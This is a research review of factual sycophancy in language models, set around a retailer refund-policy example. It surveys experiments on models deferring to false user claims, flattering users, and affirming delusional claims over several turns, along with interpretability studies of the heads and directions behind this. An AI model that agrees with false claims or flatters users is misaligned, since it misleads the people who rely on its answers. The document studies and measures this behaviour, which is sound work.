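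In August 2026, leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19, even though the test kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. The retailer's assistant might likewise correct a customer who asks whether the window is 60 days, but not one who asks it to draft a complaint about being refused a 60-day refund. The exact scores depend on how the prompts are worded. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking of models changed little.

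### The same claim from different speakers

A model might give too much weight to the user's claims specifically, or to any claim in its context. Shapira and colleagues argue for the second view. They treat factual sycophancy as a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answer using information in its context, whoever supplies it.

They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that each model had answered correctly. To each question they added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. Across prompts, they varied only the source of the endorsement, which was the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

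The same false claim changed models' answers whoever made it, but it changed far more answers when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). The tool's answer was especially influential, but most models responded nearly as strongly when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. The apparent strength of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than how it reaches the model.

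In another test, the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed a different one. Models that changed their answers sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy arose because models overlook better evidence, they should often have sided with the user. However, the prompts in this test were only a few lines long, with the two claims side by side. An assistant could pass it and still miss clause 9 in the middle of a 5,000-token policy, and then it would have nothing to weigh against the customer's claim.

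Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree to win the user's approval. They told each model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check whether the models had understood the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also added a side task in which the highest-scoring choice depended on whether the user would see it.

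This is evidence against the idea that the model flatters only when the user is watching. It does not show that approval is irrelevant, because in both conditions the model was told that only factual correctness would affect its score. Training on human ratings could also have made the model tend to agree even when no user is watching. The test also does not show whether a model that endorses the claim still represents it internally as false.

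The speaker's identity matters to some extent. In the same experiments, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues measured this difference by asking models for probabilities with no outside opinion, with a named person's opinion, and with the user's. For GPT-4o mini, another person's opinion moved the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added 0.08. For Llama 3.2 1B, another person's opinion had almost no effect, but the user's added 1.16. A general tendency to update on anyone's opinion therefore explains most of the shift in GPT-4o mini but almost none of it in Llama 3.2 1B.

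### What else changes when sycophancy falls?

Shapira and colleagues found that reducing sycophancy went with less responsiveness to credible sources. In the comparison of two Claude models described earlier, Opus 5 gave in to the user less often than Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed credible sources less often (27% against 98%), even though half of the suggestions were helpful corrections of a wrong first answer. If models gave in to users because they gave good evidence too little weight, reducing sycophancy should have made them more responsive to credible sources.

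The same thing happened within a single model. The researchers added system prompts against sycophancy, which told the model to question the user's claims and mentioned no other source. In two open models they also tried activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations along a chosen direction. With these measures, models adopted fewer suggestions from credible sources as well as from the user. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. This suggests that the remedies worked largely by making models less responsive to claims in general, although the drops were not necessarily equal in size, so some remedies may still do more good than harm.

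To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user, and estimated how much each weight $w$ supported those replies:

$$S(w) = -\,\overline{w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply, and the bar denotes an average over the examples. A high score means setting the weight to zero should make such replies less likely. The researchers used a second set of 512 examples, half neutral factual questions and half ordinary instructions, to identify weights that the model needed for other tasks. They protected the most important of these, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, or about one in ten million of the model's weights.

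After the weights were removed, Llama changed 38% of its answers on new questions with the same kinds of user message, down from 57%, and Qwen changed 29%, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The models also responded less to outside sources and to correct suggestions, though neither appeared in the examples used to select the weights. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

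| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. The effect of correct claims from reliable sources fell by 53%, while the effect of wrong claims from the user fell by 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where these effects fell by 25% and 42%. The sizes of the original shifts are not literal weights of evidence. A shift of 16.4 would mean that a user's opinion multiplied the odds by 13 million, which mainly reflects how extreme these models' raw probabilities are.

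The pruned models could still learn from examples in the prompt. In one test, the researchers replaced category names with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model had to work out their meanings from 8 or 12 examples. After pruning, Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on classifying reviews and from 42% to 43% on classifying news. Qwen's rose slightly on both, though with only 100 questions per task these small changes mean little. The removed weights therefore help a model adopt claims about an answer, but they do not control every use of context. There is no obvious reason why a remedy that targets them would help when a model overlooks a clause or forgets an instruction.

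The weights selected for sycophancy overlapped with those selected from reliable-source claims by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Their overlap with weights selected for recalling facts was only about 1%, so the larger overlap isn't just because the models were answering factual questions in both cases. But it is a little under half of the overlap between two selections for sycophancy, so some of the mechanism may respond specifically to users, as the third-party comparisons also suggest.

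These results are evidence against neglect of context as the main cause of factual sycophancy. Most of the test prompts contained no evidence for the right answer beyond the question itself, and weakening the models' response to context reduced the error. If anything, the models gave too little weight to their stored knowledge, which is the opposite of neglecting context.

### Two weeks of real conversation

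A test prompt with one sentence of opinion is unlike long-term use of a chatbot. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore had 38 US college students ask a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no earlier context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile of details about the student that a model had extracted from that history. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the change in that rate, in percentage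 points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

If sycophancy grew because a long context diluted the facts of the dilemma, the full history should have had a larger effect than the shorter profile. In the first three models, the profile had the larger effect. This is consistent with the models giving too much weight to information about the user, but the prompt that supplied the profile also told them to personalise their replies, and they may have been following that instruction. Models' explanations of political issues also moved towards a student's own views, but only to the extent that the model could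 infer those views from the history. This kind of mirroring therefore requires a model to use its context well.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Neglect of the dilemma's details could explain this, but so could a general decline in quality. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense so often with long contexts that the researchers had to exclude 38% of the student histories and 55% of the unrelated ones.

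Memory can also carry false beliefs into later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) tests this by pairing objective questions with stored notes that contain a user's strong beliefs, self-image or claimed expertise. The expertise cases are the closest to factual sycophancy, because the model may defer to an expert's clearly wrong opinion from an earlier conversation.

However, over-agreeable advice may not share a mechanism with factual sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues tested their pruned models on personal advice, the average rate of excessive agreement fell only from 92.0% to 91.3% in Llama and from 97.7% to 96.7% in Qwen. Flattering feedback on users' work did not fall either, and in Qwen it rose from 42% to 48%. The researchers found no consistent evidence of a mechanism common to factual sycophancy, flattering feedback and social validation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025)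 likewise treats agreement with a false claim and praise of the user as separate behaviours. The students' results therefore show that context can affect advice, but they are only indirect evidence about why a model accepts a false claim.

### Does the model neglect signs of reliability?

The neglect explanation works better if relevant information can include how reliable a claim is. A model that treats a guess like expert testimony has given that information too little weight. Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance, broadly, checking how far a speaker should be believed. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the same idea to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

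For a single claim, misjudging a user's reliability is equivalent to over-weighting the user. Counting a user who is right 60% of the time four times over has the same effect as mistaking that user for a source who is right 84% of the time. The two errors differ when the source is worthless. On a question with two options, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so counting it four times has no effect. If the model still shifts toward the source's answer, it has failed to account for how unreliable the source is.

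Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it that another, fictitious language model had chosen the other option, and gave that adviser's accuracy. An ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is below the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, Gemma mostly switched unless its confidence was above 77%. For stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

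Gemma therefore treated worthless advice as evidence, but it did not neglect the adviser's stated accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 50% to 70% should multiply the odds in the adviser's favour by 2.3, and Gemma's thresholds imply that it multiplied them by about seven. It seems to have given extra weight to contradiction. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Gemma could not see its first answer in these trials. When it could, it switched less than half as often, but it still over-weighted opposing advice by a factor of two after the researchers corrected for the confidence it gained from seeing its own answer. The adviser was not the user, so a tendency to please the user cannot easily explain this.

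Models do worse when they have to work out reliability for themselves. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting details about fictional people and places, so that the models could not answer from stored knowledge. Most models preferred a government source or a newspaper to a private person or a social media user. But when the prompt repeated one social media user's version, all of them preferred it to the government's. Repetition shifted the preference by 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source. When the prompt attributed the version to two social media users but stated it only once, the shift was 6 points.

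The models responded to repetition of the text, and the number of people behind it had little effect. They could judge credibility to some extent, since they preferred the same kind of source more strongly in 139 of 195 comparisons when asked directly which was more credible. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. In a long conversation, a customer who mentions the 60-day window in five messages might therefore gain influence without giving any new reason to believe it.

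This is the best case for neglect as a cause of sycophancy, and it fits earlier evidence that models barely distinguish reliable news sources from unreliable ones by name. It applies only where the context contains information about a claim's reliability that the model could overlook, such as the fact that five statements came from one person. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" gives no such information. To discount that claim properly, a model needs general knowledge of how often unsupported opinions are wrong, which it cannot get by paying more attention to the context. More attention could even increase sycophancy, because the opinion is part of the context too. System 2 Attention avoids that problem by removing the opinion before the model answers. The retailer could instead supply the missing information by stating in the system prompt that customers often misremember the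 return period and that the written policy always prevails.

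## Does a model that gives in to the user still register the right answer?

An assistant that wrongly agrees with a customer that the refund window is 60 days may have missed clause 9. It may instead have worked out from the clause that 60 days is wrong and agreed anyway. In that case, drawing more attention to the clause would not help, because the fault is in how the model selects its reply. Or the customer's claim may interfere before the model has settled on any answer. All three produce the same reply, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

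In this section, a model registers an error if its activations carry information about it. This does not imply that the model is aware of anything.

### Reading a signal and testing its use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the list $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

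$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, the activations contain that information, but the model may still not use it.

Interventions such as activation patching and ablation test whether the model uses a piece of information. Ablation either sets a head's output to zero or erases one direction from the activations. Erasing a direction amounts to setting $c$ to zero in the formula that Minder and colleagues used for their dial.

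### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applied these methods to twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user gave a right or wrong opinion about a trivia question. Another set contained plain true and false statements about different facts. For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between the right and wrong versions.

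The top heads for wrong opinions and for false statements were largely the same. In Gemma 2 2B, the two lists shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15 when the comparison task did not involve judging correctness, so these heads do not simply respond to everything.

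Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging plain statements (69% to 70%). The heads therefore help the model resist a mistaken user, although it can judge statements without them. Accuracy also held steady in Qwen2.5 32B (68.5% to 67.5%) and Qwen3 8B, but the Qwen3 result means little because the model's accuracy was 50% before and after, about what it would get by guessing if half the statements were true.

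Training against sycophancy seems to leave the signal in place. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, did so only 3.5% of the time. The number of shared heads fell only from 57 of 72 to 51. Erasing the direction that distinguishes wrong opinions from right ones raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model would still agree less often after the erasure, about 31% of the time compared with about 50% for the older one, so the new training must also have changed something that this direction does not capture.

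Pandey concludes that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway". The first half of that claim has better support than the second. The direction is an average difference between two kinds of prompt:

$$d = \overline{h}_{\text{user wrong}} - \overline{h}_{\text{user right}}$$

The average apparently includes prompts on which the model did not give in. If Gemma resisted 72% of wrong opinions, those cases could supply most of the signal, and the signal might be weak or missing in the 28% where it gave in. To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, researchers would have to find the signal in the cases where it agreed.

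Disabling the shared heads in the 70-billion-parameter models did not have the effect it had in smaller ones, perhaps because other components can do the same work. All the tests were single exchanges, so they don't cover a user who keeps pushing, like the customer in the refund example.

### Where the answer changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers from layer to layer in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 64% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

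To see when the answer formed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if they had.

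When the prompt contained an opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. The researchers write that opinions prevent a preference for the facts from emerging. This is closer to interference than to overriding, although the paper's title suggests that the model first settles on the truth and then discards it.

Their patching experiment cannot settle the question. Copying in activations from a run without the user's opinion substantially reduced Llama's sycophancy, and the reverse swap induced it. But they swapped activations at layer 32, the last layer, where doing so comes close to replacing the answer.

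One of their side findings does look like neglect, because the models made almost no use of information about how far to trust the user. The user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and Llama's activations for self-described beginners and experts largely overlapped. Shapira and colleagues found that newer models respond to a source's credibility, so this may be a limitation of older, smaller ones.

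### The opinion arrives first

The logit lens detects an answer only once the model has put it into a form ready for output, but a user's opinion could affect the computation earlier. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion and wrongly with it, so their results don't average in cases where the model kept its correct answer.

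To separate the effect of an opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer, the researchers used a control prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options. The correct answer moved from D to B, for example, so the model's output changed for a legitimate reason. They then copied activations at the last token, layer by layer, from the plain run into the control run and into the run with the opinion.

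In Llama 3.1 8B, patching began to restore the original answer in the control run only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the run with the user's opinion, patching began to restore it around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer, and it biased that retrieval.

A small group of early heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from these "opinion heads", but mostly not the correct answer. Silencing a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the top ten heads in Llama were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so the heads do more than copy an answer letter.

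The result was different when the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") without suggesting another answer. Only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. In this case the model does seem to register the right answer and then reject it. The model had just written that answer, so it was also part of the context, and the model had not overlooked it.

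Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads probably track truth rather than opinion. The user states an opinion in both kinds of prompt, so the representation of the opinion itself largely cancels out in the formula for $d$, leaving the difference between right and wrong. This objection is compatible with the claim that models register errors, but it undermines Pandey's further claim that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. Silencing Pandey's heads made Gemma more sycophantic, whereas silencing the opinion heads made Llama less so, which suggests that the two groups have opposite effects on sycophancy.

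On this reading, a signal that the user's claim is false competes with a signal carrying the claim itself, and sycophancy occurs when the second signal prevails. That fits the weak form of the hypothesis better than the two stronger ones, since these questions came with no document to neglect. A model could also register that a claim is false without having the right answer ready, just as an assistant could register that 60 days is wrong without having retrieved the 14-day limit.

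None of these studies tested a case where a policy gives the right answer and the user states a wrong one. One could run the refund case with and without the customer's claim, keep only the conversations in which the assistant gave in, and probe the model for the 14-day limit. Finding the limit would not show whether the model used it.

### Readable but not needed

Reading a signal can fall far short of showing that it matters. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 social situations under system prompts describing each kind of personality, and under a neutral prompt.

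The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only their text identified the mode 58% of the time. Probes on the activations were right every time from layer 14 onwards, but they could have been detecting which system prompt the model was given. Probe accuracy was still 97% without those prompts, when only the situation created the pressure, though the probes could also have been detecting differences in how the situations were worded.

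Adding the directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding shift in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the output less than 7% as much as wiping the whole layer did. The directions could produce the behaviour, but the model did not depend on them, which even a perfect probe would not have shown.

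The same caution applies to the claim that there are several kinds of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues found that the three modes were perfectly separable but used largely the same attention heads. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions and found a fairly unified representation in Gemma 3 12B but more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey found that agreement on contested opinions used many of the same heads as agreement on facts, but the directions for the two were nearly at right angles. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on the model and on whether one counts heads or directions.

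### What training contributes

If long inputs or weak attention made models sycophantic, models should be sycophantic before they are trained as assistants. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their chat versions. They added one of seven misleading cues to a question, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, or a wrong answer presented as the model's own. Four of the base models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at most 4% as often as their chat versions. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model switched more often than its chat version.

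OLMo 2's developers released intermediate versions of the model, so its switching rate can be compared across training stages. On questions the model could answer, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the largest change between any two stages. Most earlier accounts attribute sycophancy to preference tuning, a later stage that trains the model on people's or models' choices between replies.

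Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) agree in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference tuning is not the main source of sycophancy, but they found plenty of it in base models. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The table averages their percentages over the three models.

| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
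| Abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Agreement on opinions and social sycophancy rose after pretraining, as Gupta and colleagues' result suggests, but factual sycophancy fell in all three models. Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter after a brief cue, which a base model may not treat as part of a conversation. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and a base model continuing such a dialogue may predict a concession because people in written arguments often concede. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on base models was also mixed.

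The effect of instruction tuning on robustness also depends on model size. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied 56 models with up to 32 billion parameters and separated a model's initial preference for the true answer from its sensitivity to pressure. Instruction tuning mainly increased the initial preference. Large models usually became more robust after tuning, but small ones could become less robust. Results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to the largest models.

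Gupta and colleagues also tested whether one internal direction for following the context could account for all the cues. For every cue, in both models they checked, a direction extracted from the other cues predicted switching less well than the cue's own direction. But there was considerable overlap. In Llama, subtracting the direction for a different cue corrected 22% of the errors on average, compared with 29% for the cue's own direction and under 1% for a random one. These results count against a single direction for all the cues, but the directions may still share components. The experiments allowed no reasoning before the answer, and in a pilot with reasoning the directions were much weaker and largely different.

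### Right in isolation, wrong in conversation

A much simpler test needs no access to the model's activations. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a set of experiments posted on a forum in November 2026, simulated users put delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model over several turns. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they criticised correctly when shown the claims alone.

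Luthra then tried to correct the models mid-conversation by telling them to be honest, pointing out that their replies had made the user more confident, or having them assess their own conduct. Each correction made the models disagree openly, but they went back to affirming the claims within a few turns. Neither stating that the user was a senior figure nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect.

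The samples were small, and Luthra ran most of the interventions on Haiku 5.5 alone. The isolation test rules out a lack of knowledge. But it uses a different prompt, so the original conversation could still keep the model from applying that knowledge, just as an opinion seems to interfere with retrieval in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Luthra's preferred explanation is that the model bases each reply on its own earlier affirmations, which a brief correction cannot outweigh. If so, the model's previous replies have too much influence and the correction too little, as in some cases of instruction drift. The experiments did not test this explanation, but a new experiment could do so by replacing the earlier affirmations with neutral replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

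If the explanation is right, a model that starts out sceptical should become harder to persuade as the conversation grows. 404 Media reported such a result from a separate study of chatbots and delusional users, in which the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on.

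## Do the failures rise and fall together?

If neglect of context causes several failures, a change that makes a model neglect more of its context should make all of them more common. The easiest way to check this is to vary the prompt within one model, because the model's general ability stays fixed.

### Four measures in the same models

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured instruction-following, recall, fabrication and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. In one experiment, the models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as words to avoid or an exact closing sentence. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other models followed every rule in 0% to 2% of essays with 80 rules.

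Some of this fall is expected, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given 10, about 77% of its essays with 40 rules would still have been perfect. Only 24% were, which suggests that it also became less reliable on each rule. That could be neglect, but it is also harder to fit dozens of required words into a short essay.

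In the other experiment, the models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens about an invented universe, so they could not answer from stored knowledge. Eliav asked them for facts that were in the text, for facts that were not, and to confirm false claims, such as that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. Eliav presented the same facts in markdown, plain text, prose and tables.

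| Model | Tokens of context | Recall, worst to best format | Declined to answer when given a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,000 | 98–100% | 0% |
| | 64,000 | 98–100% | 70% |
| | 128,000 | 38–87% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,000 | 98–100% | 15% |
| | 256,000 | 85–97% | 58% |
| | 512,000 | 67–87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,000 | 98–100% | 0% |
| | 256,000 | 90–95% | 35% |
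| | 512,000 | 93–100% | 25% |

Recall errors and refusals both became more common in long contexts, but fabrication and sycophancy did not. The models never invented an absent fact in 5,760 answers. They agreed with a false claim only 19 times in total, and at most 5 times out of 60 in any one condition.

The models declined to answer, although neglect should have made them more likely to agree with the user, because a model that has lost track of the star's real width has less information to contradict the user's figure. Whether a model finds a fact is therefore partly separate from what it does when it cannot find one. Suppose the retailer's assistant misses clause 9 in 30% of conversations and sides with the customer in half of those, so that it is sycophantic in 15% of conversations. If its developer trains it to say that it cannot find the rule, sycophancy falls to zero, but the assistant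 still misses the clause in 30% of conversations.

Failed recall does not explain all the refusals, either. With 64,000 tokens of context, Haiku declined to answer 70% of the questions containing a false fact, yet answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly. The two sets asked about different facts, which may account for part of the gap. But the false facts also seem to have kept Haiku from using information it could find.

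The low rates of fabrication and sycophancy are limited evidence, because a measure that stays at zero cannot show whether it would have risen with another. Eliav also counted any refusal as a correct answer to a question about an absent fact, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on those questions. When the fact was present, Sonnet 5 made 20 recall errors in 60 attempts on the longest markdown text. About five of these were false answers, which are contextual hallucinations in the ordinary sense.

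Eliav varied the number of rules and the length of the context in separate experiments, so the results cannot show whether lapses in instruction-following and recall occur in the same conversations. The effect of format suggests that one can change without the other. Switching from plain text to markdown raised Haiku's recall at 128,000 tokens from 38% to 82%, but changed its adherence to rules by about 2 points at most.

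Sonnet 5 resisted false facts in Eliav's tests, where a document gave the correct answer, but readily adopted users' suggestions in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, where it had only its stored knowledge to rely on. How sycophantic a model appears can depend more on the test than on the model.

### Does length or content drive sycophancy?

Luthra suggested that models keep affirming a user's claims because they have already affirmed them. A much larger study, Prasad's *The Behavioral Ratchet* (2026), gives this some support. Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models with 32,000-token context windows. In each trial, Prasad filled between none and all of the window with a made-up conversation, then had the user state something false and ask the model to confirm it. The made-up conversation consisted of neutral talk about subjects such as cooking, exchanges in which the model agreed with the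 user, or exchanges in which it corrected the user.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Empty window | Full window | After agreement | After neutral talk | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N | 27.7 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19.0 | 22.7 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 13.6 |
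| Mistral 24B | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.6 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Filling the context window raised sycophancy by 4 to 11 points in the three smaller models and changed it by no more than about 3 points in the larger ones. In every model, sycophantic replies were 1.6 to 2.7 times as common after a history of agreement as after a history of corrections.

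Even in small models, the effect of length does not look much like dilution. In Qwen 7B, sycophancy jumped once neutral conversation filled 1% of the context window, or about 320 tokens. If dilution were the cause, sycophancy should have kept rising as the rest of the window filled.

In a follow-up with the context window half full, inserting one correction was enough to counteract the history in large models, while small models needed 5 to 10. The models seem to have continued whatever pattern their earlier replies set. Part of the difference could also be reasonable, because a user the model has often corrected has proved unreliable. Prasad built each type of history from only ten template exchanges, which repeated about six times in a full window. This repetition may have exaggerated the models' tendency to copy the pattern.

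*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study of sycophancy in 14 models, also found that content mattered more than length. Adding 32,000 tokens of neutral conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on average, whereas user profiles and personas raised it. Jain and colleagues had found earlier that a short profile of the user often had a larger effect than a full history. So in larger models, a longer context can reduce recall while leaving sycophancy almost unchanged.

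### Trends across model generations

In November 2026, a Russian news article, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reported that two of the best-known failures had moved in opposite directions. The article was based on *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), in which two Stanford researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

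For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and compared the effect expected in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if the projected effect was no more than a fifth of the original. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had strengthened. The findings most closely related to the four failures did not all have the same outcome.

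| Type of failure | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-in-the-middle effect | Models miss facts in the middle of long contexts | Expired |
| Instruction-following | Models do worse when instructions span several turns | Weakened |
| Closed-book hallucination | Models fabricate citations | Expired |
| Closed-book hallucination | Models invent names of software packages | Weakened |
| Factual sycophancy | Models abandon correct answers when challenged | Expired |
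| Flattery | Models' praise follows the user's preference | Strengthened |

The news article's claim about sycophancy therefore holds for one kind of praise, but not for giving in on facts. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found no upward trend in how far models' arguments favoured the choice the user was already leaning towards. They sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies.

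The contrast in the headline is weak evidence about neglect of context, because fabricated citations are usually closed-book hallucinations, made without a source text to consult, and praise that follows a preference need not involve overlooking anything. The findings on facts in long contexts, instructions over several turns and correct answers under challenge are more relevant. All three effects shrank, as we would expect if they had a common cause. But models also stopped miscounting letters and making mistakes in arithmetic with unusual number bases, and those errors are unlikely to come from neglected context.

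A failure can also count as "expired" while it still occurs. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations in the original 2023 study, so if the effect is simply that rate, the failure would count as expired in a model that fabricated 11%. Queen and Zou did find that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations when asked for a short literature review.

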